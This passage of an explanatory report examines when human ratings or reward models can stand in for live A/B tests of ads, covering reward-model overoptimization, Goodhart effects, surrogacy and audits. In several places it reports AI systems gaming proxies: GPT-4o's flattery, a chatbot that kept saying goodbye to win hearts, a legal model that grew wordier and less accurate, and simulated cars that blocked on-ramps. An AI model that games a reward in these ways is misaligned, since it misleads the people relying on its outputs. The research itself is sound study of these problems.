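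OpenAI then said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and that it would add tests for flattery. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what a developer should want, but it takes much longer to measure than a button press. OpenAI discovered the flattery problem within days of the release, but a decline in satisfaction over several months would be far harder to trace to one update.

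## How much does optimising a weak proxy gain, and when does it backfire?

Choosing texts by a weak proxy improves the outcome on average, even though the proxy often picks the worse of two texts. The gain is easy to calculate if the texts resemble those used to test the proxy. Training a model hard against the proxy produces different texts, for which the proxy may be useless or misleading, and the outcome can end up worse than with no optimisation.

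### Choosing the best of several texts

Suppose an advertiser has *n* versions of an ad, asks raters to score each one and runs the version with the highest score. Let *X* be the score and *Y* the outcome, such as pCTR, both in standard deviations from the average. If the two jointly follow a bell curve with correlation *ρ*, then

*Y* = *ρX* + √(1 − *ρ*²) × *Z*

where *Z* is everything that affects the outcome but has nothing to do with the score. Choosing the highest *X* leaves *Z* at its average of zero, so the average gain in the outcome is

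*ρ* × (expected highest of *n* draws from a standard bell curve)

The table uses the two correlations worked out earlier for the ad study. The correlation is 0.31 if raters match pCTR in 60% of all pairs, and about 0.13 if they reach 60% only on the pairs with the most lopsided votes. The second value is the better fit.

| Texts to choose from | Gain if *ρ* = 0.13 | Gain if *ρ* = 0.31 | Gain with a perfect judge |
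|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 3.24 |

Suppose the versions have an average CTR of 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Choosing the highest-rated of four with a correlation of 0.13 would yield about 1.3% more clicks, and choosing the highest-rated of 16 with a correlation of 0.31 would yield about 5.5% more. Returns diminish quickly, since rating 16 texts takes four times as much work as rating four but yields less than twice the gain at the same correlation.

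The benefit of choosing the raters' favourite text shows only over many ads, because any single choice is unreliable. With four texts and a correlation of 0.13 between ratings and outcomes, the favourite performs best only about 30% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and it does worse than the average text about 45% of the time.

### Does a 60% match cap the improvement?

Murakami and colleagues suggest that preference can pick the winner of a pair at most 60% of the time. Even if they are right, that doesn't limit the average gain. A 60% match across all pairs corresponds to a correlation of 0.31. At that correlation, choosing the most preferred of 1,000 texts would gain 1.00 standard deviations on average if the bell curve held that far out, about as much as a perfect judge would gain by choosing from four.

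The gain also depends on which pairs the raters get wrong. For example, raters might pick the ad with the higher CTR in six of ten pairs, a match rate of 60%. If the CTRs differ by 0.5 percentage points in those six pairs and by 0.1 points in the other four, following the raters gives an average CTR 0.13 points higher than tossing a coin. If they differ by 0.1 points in the six and 0.5 points in the four, the average is 0.07 points lower than with a coin toss.

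Meta's AdLlama is evidence against a cap on how much optimising a weak proxy can gain. Jiang and colleagues trained it with a reward model that was right on only about 57% of pairs, yet giving advertisers the tool probably raised their CTR.

Accuracy on pairs is also a poor predictor of which reward model will train the best language model. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, treating another reward model as the truth. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4, and sometimes negative, even after they adjusted accuracy to ignore errors that were probably harmless.

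Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly favours texts that the model already writes fairly often and that score above its current average, so a wrong score for a text it almost never writes has little effect. Some errors even help. If a model often writes mediocre texts and rarely writes excellent ones, giving the mediocre texts an accurate, moderate score can keep the model writing them, while scoring them too low pushes it towards the excellent ones.

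Accuracy still matters. In the bell-curve calculation, halving the correlation halves the gain, and a match rate of 50% means no gain.

### Why the calculation fails under stronger optimisation

The correlation in the formula is measured on ordinary texts, but strong optimisation produces texts unlike them. For example, every ad in the ad study had at most 30 characters, and raters tended to prefer longer ones. On a hypothetical platform that allows longer ads, each extra character up to 30 might add 0.02 points to CTR, and each character beyond 30 might remove 0.05. Among ads of 20 to 30 characters, the raters' preference for longer ads would predict clicks well. Lengthening an ad from 24 characters to 30 would add 0.12 points. Lengthening it further to 42, the average after preference training, would remove 0.60, leaving CTR 0.48 points below where it started. Researchers could not detect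 this drop from data on ads of up to 30 characters, even with more raters.

Using a weak proxy to choose among a few finished texts is much safer than training a model on it. When an advertiser picks the best of *n* texts, no kind of text can become more than *n* times as common as it was in the model's output. If 1% of a model's ads are far too long, at most 4% of the ads picked from sets of four will be. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update builds on the shift made by the previous one.

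Selection can also backfire when there are enough candidates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible texts. The model writes a good text (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a fair one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. Their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad text, which might be far too long, for instance, scores slightly higher than the good one. The averages below are calculated from these numbers.

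| Texts to choose from | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Quality is highest when the proxy is used to choose from four texts. With 19 texts, quality falls below its level without selection, even though the proxy score keeps rising. This happens despite a correlation of 0.88 between the proxy and quality before selection, far stronger than any correlation in the ad study. The proxy backfires because its worst error is on a text too rare to affect the correlation much, whereas even a weak proxy never backfires on average if its errors follow a bell curve.

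### Measuring the rise and fall

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study of models from the GPT-3 generation. Because human judgments would have cost too much, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, optimised texts against a proxy, and scored those texts with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score usually rose at first and later fell.

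They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is zero if a model's mix of texts hasn't changed and grows as the mix moves away from the original. Choosing the best of *n* texts gives a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 0.64 for four texts and 1.84 for 16. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score was close to

- *d*(*α* − *βd*) for choosing the best of *n*
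- *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

Here *α* reflects the early gains and *β* the later losses, and both can depend on the proxy's size and training data. For choosing the best of *n* texts, the formula gives the largest gain at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and no gain at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Penalising KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score available at a given distance.

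The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments are used as the measure of true quality. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so training probably exploited other traits too.

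Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which scores every text too high by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so choosing by it does no harm. The risk depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the texts that optimisation makes more common.

### Errors that more ratings can remove

Random error alone reduces the gain from optimising a proxy but doesn't make the true value fall on average. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the true value plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed. For each point the proxy score rises, the expected true value rises by a fraction of a point equal to the true value's share of the proxy's variance. With a correlation of 0.31, that share is about 10%, so a text that scores ten points above average on the proxy is about one point better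 than average in true value. Noise of this kind can't explain why the gold scores fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as when a proxy learns to reward ever longer answers.

More raters or more comparisons reduce random error, but the gain from extra data grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out a limit from the fact that *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* texts. A developer who knows nothing about any other text can't do better than choose the best of those. In the simplest case, where every text is a possible answer to every request, the gain in standard deviations is at most

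√(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*M*)))

where *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If *K* is large, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about 38%.

Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted shape well. For the smallest proxy model, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, and a curve based on ln *M* did almost as well. A straight line in *M* explained only 57%. The shape was similar when random noise changed a third of the labels.

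In both studies, however, the gold model supplied the labels and scored the results, so more labels could only bring the proxy closer to the target. With ads, raters supply the labels but searchers decide the outcome, so more labels can't remove the difference between what raters prefer and what searchers do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this kind of mismatch, between what people label as better and what developers want.

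The two kinds of error can look identical until someone collects more ratings. A reward model trained only on short ads might wrongly predict high ratings for 42-character ads, and collecting ratings of such ads would correct the error. But raters did like the overlong ads that preference training produced, so more ratings would only have confirmed their preference for length.

### Rare texts with extreme scores

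The bell-curve calculation also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens without that assumption. It treats the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and considers a developer who keeps only texts that score above a very high cut-off. If the errors are independent of the true value and have light tails, as on a bell curve, raising the cut-off keeps improving the texts that pass, without limit if the true value has no upper limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true value, the texts that pass eventually become no better than average as the cut-off rises, because the highest scores go to the texts with the largest errors.

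Suppose a reward model has a glitch that gives a huge score to one text in 1,000, regardless of quality. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of four texts would get a glitched one only 0.4% of the time and lose almost nothing. Picking from 1,000 texts, they would get one 63% of the time. With 5,000 texts, this would rise to 99%, wiping out nearly all the benefit of choosing.

Penalising KL divergence from the original model may not help. If glitched texts score extremely high, a model could write them so rarely that it stayed very close to the original and still get a high average score. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores have heavy tails, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence.

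Votes from ten raters can't have this problem of heavy tails, since no text can receive more than ten. Scores from reward models trained on votes have no upper limit. The two models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly gave scores consistent with light tails, although nobody can check every possible text.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a gain in true value either, because errors may depend on quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the proxy is perfectly accurate for very good and very bad texts but noisy for middling ones. Although its errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores go to middling texts with large positive errors, and strong selection brings the average true value back to where it began. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why gold scores fell in the OpenAI experiments.

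### How little a correlation guarantees

Developers usually know that their proxy correlates with the true goal under ordinary behaviour, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from this assumption in *Correlated Proxies*. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times when cars drive as people do. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

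They prove a lower limit on the true gain that doesn't require a bell curve. With both gains in standard deviations, it is

true gain ≥ (1/*ρ*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *ρ*²) × χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the mix of texts has moved. It grows much faster than KL divergence when a model starts producing texts that the original would hardly ever write. For choosing the best of *n* it equals (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1), which makes it possible to apply the result to ads:

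| Texts to choose from, with *ρ* = 0.31 | Gain on a bell curve | Guaranteed by the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.17 | +0.05 |
| 4 | +0.32 | −0.16 |
| 16 | +0.55 | −2.6 |

With a correlation of 0.31, choosing the higher-rated of two texts is certain to help on average, but choosing the highest-rated of a larger set is not. With a correlation of 0.13, even choosing between two isn't certain to help. These are worst cases, and real texts will usually do better. However, the positive gains for four or 16 texts depend on assumptions about rare texts that the correlation alone can't support.

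Limiting how far a model moves from its starting point helps in practice. The study's language-model experiment used a larger reward model's scores as the truth. The original model scored 16.4, and training on the proxy without a limit reduced this to 9.2. With a KL penalty the score rose to 16.8, and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.9. However, both penalised scores come from the best of several penalty strengths, and a developer who could see only the proxy wouldn't know which one that was.

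### Is mild optimisation worth it?

Much of this evidence uses one model to judge another, but a live experiment at Meta used real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would give a reply a heart. They trained three versions of the chatbot for helpfulness and safety, giving predicted hearts no weight, a small weight or a larger one, and randomly assigned users to the versions.

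| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts kept rising with the larger weight, but the training had gone too far to produce a useful chatbot. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version repeatedly said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Han and colleagues had made sure that the reward model did not favour long replies, and average length barely changed, but this did not prevent the goodbye shortcut.

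The version trained with a small weight on hearts supports the view that mild optimisation of an imperfect proxy is usually worthwhile. It earned more hearts (the true increase could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%), lost little helpfulness and did not repeat its goodbyes. However, both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The OpenAI experiments also support mild optimisation, because gold scores generally rose before they fell. An advertiser who already has four sensible ads and can get cheap ratings has little reason to choose one at random instead of using the ratings.

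Mild optimisation can still fail if the proxy has no real connection to the goal. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal model trained against a proxy reward and tested on whether its answers were correct. On 320 test examples, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only four went from wrong to right, while answers grew by an average of 86 words. On a separate set of 84, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run. KL divergence at that point was only about 0.007, compared with 0.64 for choosing the best of four texts, although Gao and colleagues warn against comparing it across methods.

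During that training, the correlation between the proxy reward and correctness stayed near zero and was often negative. With no correlation, even the bell-curve formula predicts no gain. The developers could measure the correlation because they could check the answers, whereas an advertiser would have to collect clicks on some of the model's new ads to measure it.

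## When can ratings stand in for a live test?

Ratings can stand in for a live test if past changes that raised ratings also tended to improve the outcome. Showing this requires a record of many similar changes, each with both ratings and live results. The ad study has no such record because its rewrites never ran as live ads.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, explains what such a record has to show. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, writes about companies that change an AI product, score its output and then decide whether to release the new version. The same reasoning applies to replacing one ad with another. Every change has a true effect on ratings and a true effect on the outcome, such as clicks. Ratings have trial-level surrogacy if the effect on ratings predicts the effect on the outcome across comparable changes.

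Companies usually compare an AI judge with people, for example by checking whether it gives individual outputs the same labels or ranks AI models in the same order. These checks don't involve the outcome. An AI judge that agreed with the ad raters on every pair would predict clicks only as well as they do.

### Surrogacy within users and across changes

A rating can fully explain how a change affects individual users and still be useless for choosing between changes. Suppose that within each live test, rewriting an ad affects clicks only by changing how much each user likes it, which statisticians call unit-level surrogacy. Suppose also that users who like an ad more are more likely to click for some products but less likely for others, perhaps because an amusing ad satisfies them without a visit. If the two kinds of product are equally common, a rewrite that raises liking is as likely to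 lose clicks as to gain them.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose shortening an ad pleases readers and also makes the link easier to spot, and every rewrite raises average liking and clicks by matching amounts. Among users who like the ad equally, those who saw the shorter version still click more, so liking doesn't account for the effect. Yet a company that knew the effect on liking could calculate the effect on clicks exactly. Schultzberg uses two such cases to prove that neither form of surrogacy implies the other. Evidence about users therefore can't show which ad to run, just as correlations among smokers couldn't show which anti-smoking message to choose.

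### Correcting the record for noise

Ratings and live tests both measure effects with error, which makes the relationship between them look weaker than it is. The reliability of a set of measured effects is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the changes. On average, in a large record,

observed squared correlation = (reliability of ratings) × (reliability of outcomes) × (true squared correlation)

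Schultzberg's example is an AI customer-support agent. A judge scores the share of its replies that resolve the customer's problem, and the outcome is the share of problems that stay resolved for a week without help from a person. The reliabilities are 0.8 for the ratings and 0.5 for the outcomes. A true squared correlation of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, so a company could easily dismiss a useful rating.

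The correction requires knowing how large the errors are. In the example, the measured effects on ratings have a variance of 5, of which 1 is noise, and the measured effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.18, of which 0.09 is noise. Unrelated errors don't change the covariance on average, and the squared covariance here is 0.216. Dividing it by the product of the measured variances gives a squared correlation of 0.216/(5 × 0.18) = 0.24. Subtracting the noise from each variance first gives 0.216/(4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

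The corrected figure can still be imprecise. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true value of 0.5, and as much noise as signal in both measures, the uncorrected estimates averaged about 0.13. The corrected estimates averaged 0.53, but a typical one was off by about 0.17.

The correction fails if the two sets of errors are correlated, as they may be when the same users supply both measures. A group that happens to contain more active users will score higher on almost everything. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) suggest revealing the problem by reshuffling users into groups at random. Effects on different measures will still appear related, even though no group has received a different product. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors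 made a true value of 0.6 look like 0.86. Ad ratings largely avoid this problem because the raters and the searchers are different people.

Bias is harder to remove than noise. In the customer-support example, a judge that is three percentage points less likely to recognise a good reply from the new version makes a real improvement of 2 points look like a loss of 0.25 points. Scoring more replies makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. For the same reason, the correction can't make up for the 60% match between ad raters and predicted click-through rate (pCTR), since some of the click model's errors may be systematic.

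### Ship, test or kill

A company can use its record of past changes to estimate, from a new change's effect on ratings, the chance that the change will fail to help. Under Schultzberg's rule, the company releases ("ships") the change if that chance is at most 10%, abandons ("kills") it if the chance that it would help is at most 10%, and runs a live test otherwise. The company can choose a limit other than 10%.

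If effects follow a bell curve, the thresholds take only a few steps to calculate. In the customer-support example, past changes raised ratings by 0.5 points on average and the outcome by 0.05. After allowing for noise in the new rating, each extra point of rating predicts another 0.093 points of outcome. A change that raises the rating by 2.94 points therefore has a predicted benefit of

0.05 + 0.093 × (2.94 − 0.5) = 0.28 points

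The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.22 points. Zero is about 1.28 standard deviations below the prediction, so there is a 10% chance that the change has no effect or does harm. The company ships any change that raises the rating by at least 2.94 points, drops any that lowers it by 3.02 or more, and tests everything in between.

| True squared correlation | Ship at or above | Shipped | Killed | Tested live |
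|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 points | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even when ratings and outcomes are strongly related, most changes still need a live test. Most shipped changes are well past the threshold, so only about 5% of those in the middle row fail to help.

Under this rule, almost every pair in the ad study would still need a live test. If preference and pCTR have a correlation of 0.31 and neither text has a general advantage, the raters' preference would have to be 3.9 standard deviations from an even split before the chance of a wrong choice fell to 10%. About one pair in 12,000 is that lopsided. With the more likely correlation of 0.13, the preference would have to be nearly 10 standard deviations from even.

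A 10% limit makes sense for a company that can keep a product that already works. It is too strict for an advertiser who has two new ads, can't spare traffic for a test and would otherwise choose at random. The rule also limits how often releases fail, regardless of how much is at stake. An advertiser who cares about average clicks can gain from a rating that is wrong 40% of the time.

The thresholds are more reliable when they are estimated from more past changes. In simulations with a 5% limit and 100 past changes, estimation errors led to a rule that broke the limit in 20% of cases. With 400 past changes, that share fell to 6%.

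The past changes must also be of the same kind as the new one. Suppose small wording edits usually lower both ratings and clicks, while better offers usually raise both. Ratings could then correlate strongly with clicks across all past changes, even if they predicted nothing within either kind. Schultzberg gives an example in which the squared correlation is zero within each of two groups but 0.81 across the two combined. The workshop experts also agreed that a proxy learned from one kind of experiment, such as tests of notifications, could be very misleading for another, such as tests of ranking.

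### A trial on Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the rule on 183 pairs of headlines from the Upworthy archive. Each pair came from a different test, and switching from one headline to the other counted as the change. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each headline five times on a scale from 0 to 100.

The corrected squared correlation between the effects on ratings and on clicks was 0.023, or a correlation of about 0.15. Noise can't explain this weak correlation, because the reliabilities were high, at 0.93 for ratings and 0.74 for clicks. Under the rule, a headline would have shipped without a live test only if it scored at least 134 points higher than its rival. That is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes needed a live test.

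A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to win a click, so this trial did not test human preference. Upworthy's readers often clicked out of curiosity, which gave informative headlines no obvious advantage. Rating appeal instead, or using human raters, could produce a different result. The trial does show that the rule gives sensible results when a precise rating has little connection to the outcome.

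### Why ratings still need audits

Once a company starts releasing changes on ratings alone, it no longer learns whether those changes work. The company then runs live tests only on changes with middling ratings, and those tests may not show it if high ratings stop predicting better outcomes.

Ratings are likely to stop predicting clicks when people write for the ratings. An advertiser who learns that raters like brackets may add them to every ad, and the new ads will get high ratings whether or not searchers care about brackets. One expert at the workshop described a similar problem with user activity. Activity in the first week may predict activity two months later, but a company can raise the early figure by sending a notification every seven days, and then the early figure no longer predicts the later one. Sigerson and colleagues call this metric gaming.

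The remedy is to audit the ratings by running live tests on a random sample of high-rated changes anyway. Schultzberg simulated a product for which, from a certain date, rating gains beyond 2 points reduced the benefit to users. Without audits, 31% of shipped changes failed to help, three times the intended limit. Monitoring the ordinary live tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations, while auditing 40% of the shipped changes detected it in 96%, usually within three or four rounds of releases. The company can release a change while auditing it by keeping a small share of users on the old version, so an audit uses some traffic but doesn't delay the release.

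The audited changes have to be a random sample. If managers test only the changes they have doubts about, the results won't show how the rule performs on the rest.

### When the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

A change can improve a proxy that is positively associated with the outcome and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for irregular heartbeats. People with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, and the drug made them less frequent, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

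Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging this danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises. They apply to ads as well:

- Could the change harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy? Brackets might please raters but use up space that a useful search term could have filled.
- Could something else explain the association between the proxy and the outcome? Famous brands may hire better writers and also get more clicks because people know the name.
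- Could the change affect the proxy in one group of people, while the proxy affects the outcome in another? A rewrite might appeal mainly to people who would never click on any ad.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared forecasts based on 14 days of data with 63-day results at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, and the forecasts never favoured a version that proved significantly harmful. But calling every version "no significant difference" would have been right about 79% of the time, so the 95% is less impressive than it sounds. The forecasts also identified only 65% of the versions that had a significant benefit at 63 days.

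Netflix predicted a behaviour from an early measurement of the same behaviour, and the 63-day average included the first 14 days. A rater's opinion has no such built-in connection to clicks, so the Netflix result is weak evidence about ratings.

The experts in the workshop mostly agreed that effects rarely change direction over time, but they named content quality as an exception. Facebook turned off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube showed fewer "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. An advertiser who replaced ratings with clicks would therefore be measuring something closer to the outcome that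 matters, but short-term clicks could still mislead about long-term effects.

### Choosing and combining proxies

A company with many past experiments can let them show which proxy to use. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect:

quality = (correlation between the true effects) / √(1 + noise/signal)

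Here "noise" is the variance of the measurement error in the proxy's effect, and "signal" is the variance of its true effects. Noise shrinks as an experiment grows, so the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose proxy A has a true correlation of 0.8 with the outcome and a noise-to-signal ratio of 15, and proxy B has a true correlation of 0.4 and a ratio of 0.44. Their qualities are 0.20 and 0.33, so B is better. In an experiment 100 times as large, their qualities are 0.75 and 0.40, so A is better.

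By the same logic, ratings can also be useful when an ad gets little traffic. Suppose ads have a click-through rate (CTR) of about 1%, and the true difference in CTR between the two ads in a pair has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Ratings that correlate at 0.13 with that difference are as informative as a live test that shows each ad about 340 times. At a correlation of 0.31, they are as informative as a test that shows each ad about 2,100 times, which might take a small advertiser months but could be done quickly by one with heavy traffic.

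Tripuraneni and colleagues applied their method to 307 experiments on a large recommendation system. The best single proxy had a quality of 0.26, and their weighted blend of three proxies had a quality of 0.30. If effects follow a bell curve, a quality of 0.30 means the blend gets the direction right about 60% of the time. This is similar to the result for unanimous ad raters, but it covers all the experiments and concerns true effects instead of predictions.

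*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to combine proxies. Researchers use existing data to predict a long-term outcome from several short-term ones. They then run an experiment, calculate this prediction, called the surrogate index, for each participant, and compare the averages for the treated and untreated groups. An advertiser could predict purchases this way from clicks, time on the page and items added to a basket.

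The comparison gives the true long-term effect if three assumptions hold. First, assignment to the groups must be random, or as good as random once the analysis accounts for people's known characteristics. Second, the short-term outcomes must capture the treatment's whole effect on the long-term outcome. Third, the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in the existing data as in the experiment.

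Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California. Using six quarters of data, they could estimate the effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full results. They propose building a library of short-term measures that have worked for particular kinds of programme. Ratings alone would be a poor index for ads, because wording can affect whether a searcher clicks in ways that a rater's choice doesn't capture.

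In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren apply the same assumptions to language models that stand in for users. They adjusted the model's answers using real click data from other Upworthy tests. The two most flexible adjustments recovered 62% and 68% of the real effect of question headlines, up from 39% without adjustment. They conclude that these adjustments close the gap, which overstates the result, although the remaining difference could be due to chance.

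They also point out that a test on simulated users, unlike a live test, which is correct by design, is correct only if its assumptions hold. Those assumptions are hardest to defend for new kinds of change, where a substitute would save the most. They suggest running a small live pilot, and a larger one when a wrong decision would have serious consequences or the change is unlike earlier ones. The same advice applies when human ratings are used in place of a live test.

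### A study that would settle the ad question

The decisive study would collect ratings, predictions and live results for the same pairs of ads. CyberAgent already has a click model, thousands of pairs with ten votes each, and most of what else the study requires. It would still need advertisers willing to run both versions.

The researchers could use the existing votes to choose 1,200 pairs: 400 with a unanimous favourite, 400 with seven or eight votes for the favourite and 400 with a close vote. Fifty new raters would judge each pair, and the researchers could randomly draw smaller panels of any size from them. This would take 60,000 votes, compared with 164,600 in AdParaphrase v2.0. The click model would score every ad before the live test, so the researchers could also check its accuracy against the real clicks.

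In the live test, the ad platform would have to choose between the two versions at random for each search, with any automatic preference for the better performer turned off. The number of appearances each ad needs for an 80% chance of a significant difference at the 5% level is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true CTRs of the two ads.

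| CTRs of the two ads | Appearances needed per ad |
|---|---|
| 1.00% and 1.20% | 43,000 |
| 1.00% and 1.10% | 163,000 |
| 1.00% and 1.05% | 637,000 |

Paraphrases of an ad may well have CTRs within 10% of each other, so getting a clear winner in every pair would be very expensive. The study doesn't need one, because it is estimating how often ratings match clicks across many pairs. With 40,000 appearances of each ad, the better of two ads with CTRs of 1.0% and 1.1% would be ahead about 92% of the time. If raters picked the truly better ad in 70% of such pairs, their picks would match the recorded clicks in about 67%. To correct for the difference, the researchers could estimate the noise in the click counts by splitting each ad's appearances into two random halves and checking how often the same ad wins in both.

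Each group of 400 pairs would need 32 million appearances and would give a match rate accurate to within about six percentage points. The whole study would need 96 million appearances, a fraction of the views in Upworthy's tests.

Conversions, such as purchases or sign-ups, are too rare to compare pair by pair. If 5% of clicks lead to a conversion, detecting a 10% difference in conversions per appearance would take about 3.3 million appearances of each ad. But the researchers could compare total conversions for all the preferred ads with the total for the others. Among the 400 unanimous pairs, each group would have about 8,000 conversions, enough to detect a difference of 4% to 5%. That would test whether the ads people prefer bring fewer clicks but more customers, as the small live tests on Google Ads suggested.

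Each pair would also provide measured effects on ratings and clicks. With 1,200 pairs, an advertiser could estimate how strongly raters must prefer an ad of this kind before it is safe to run it without a live test.
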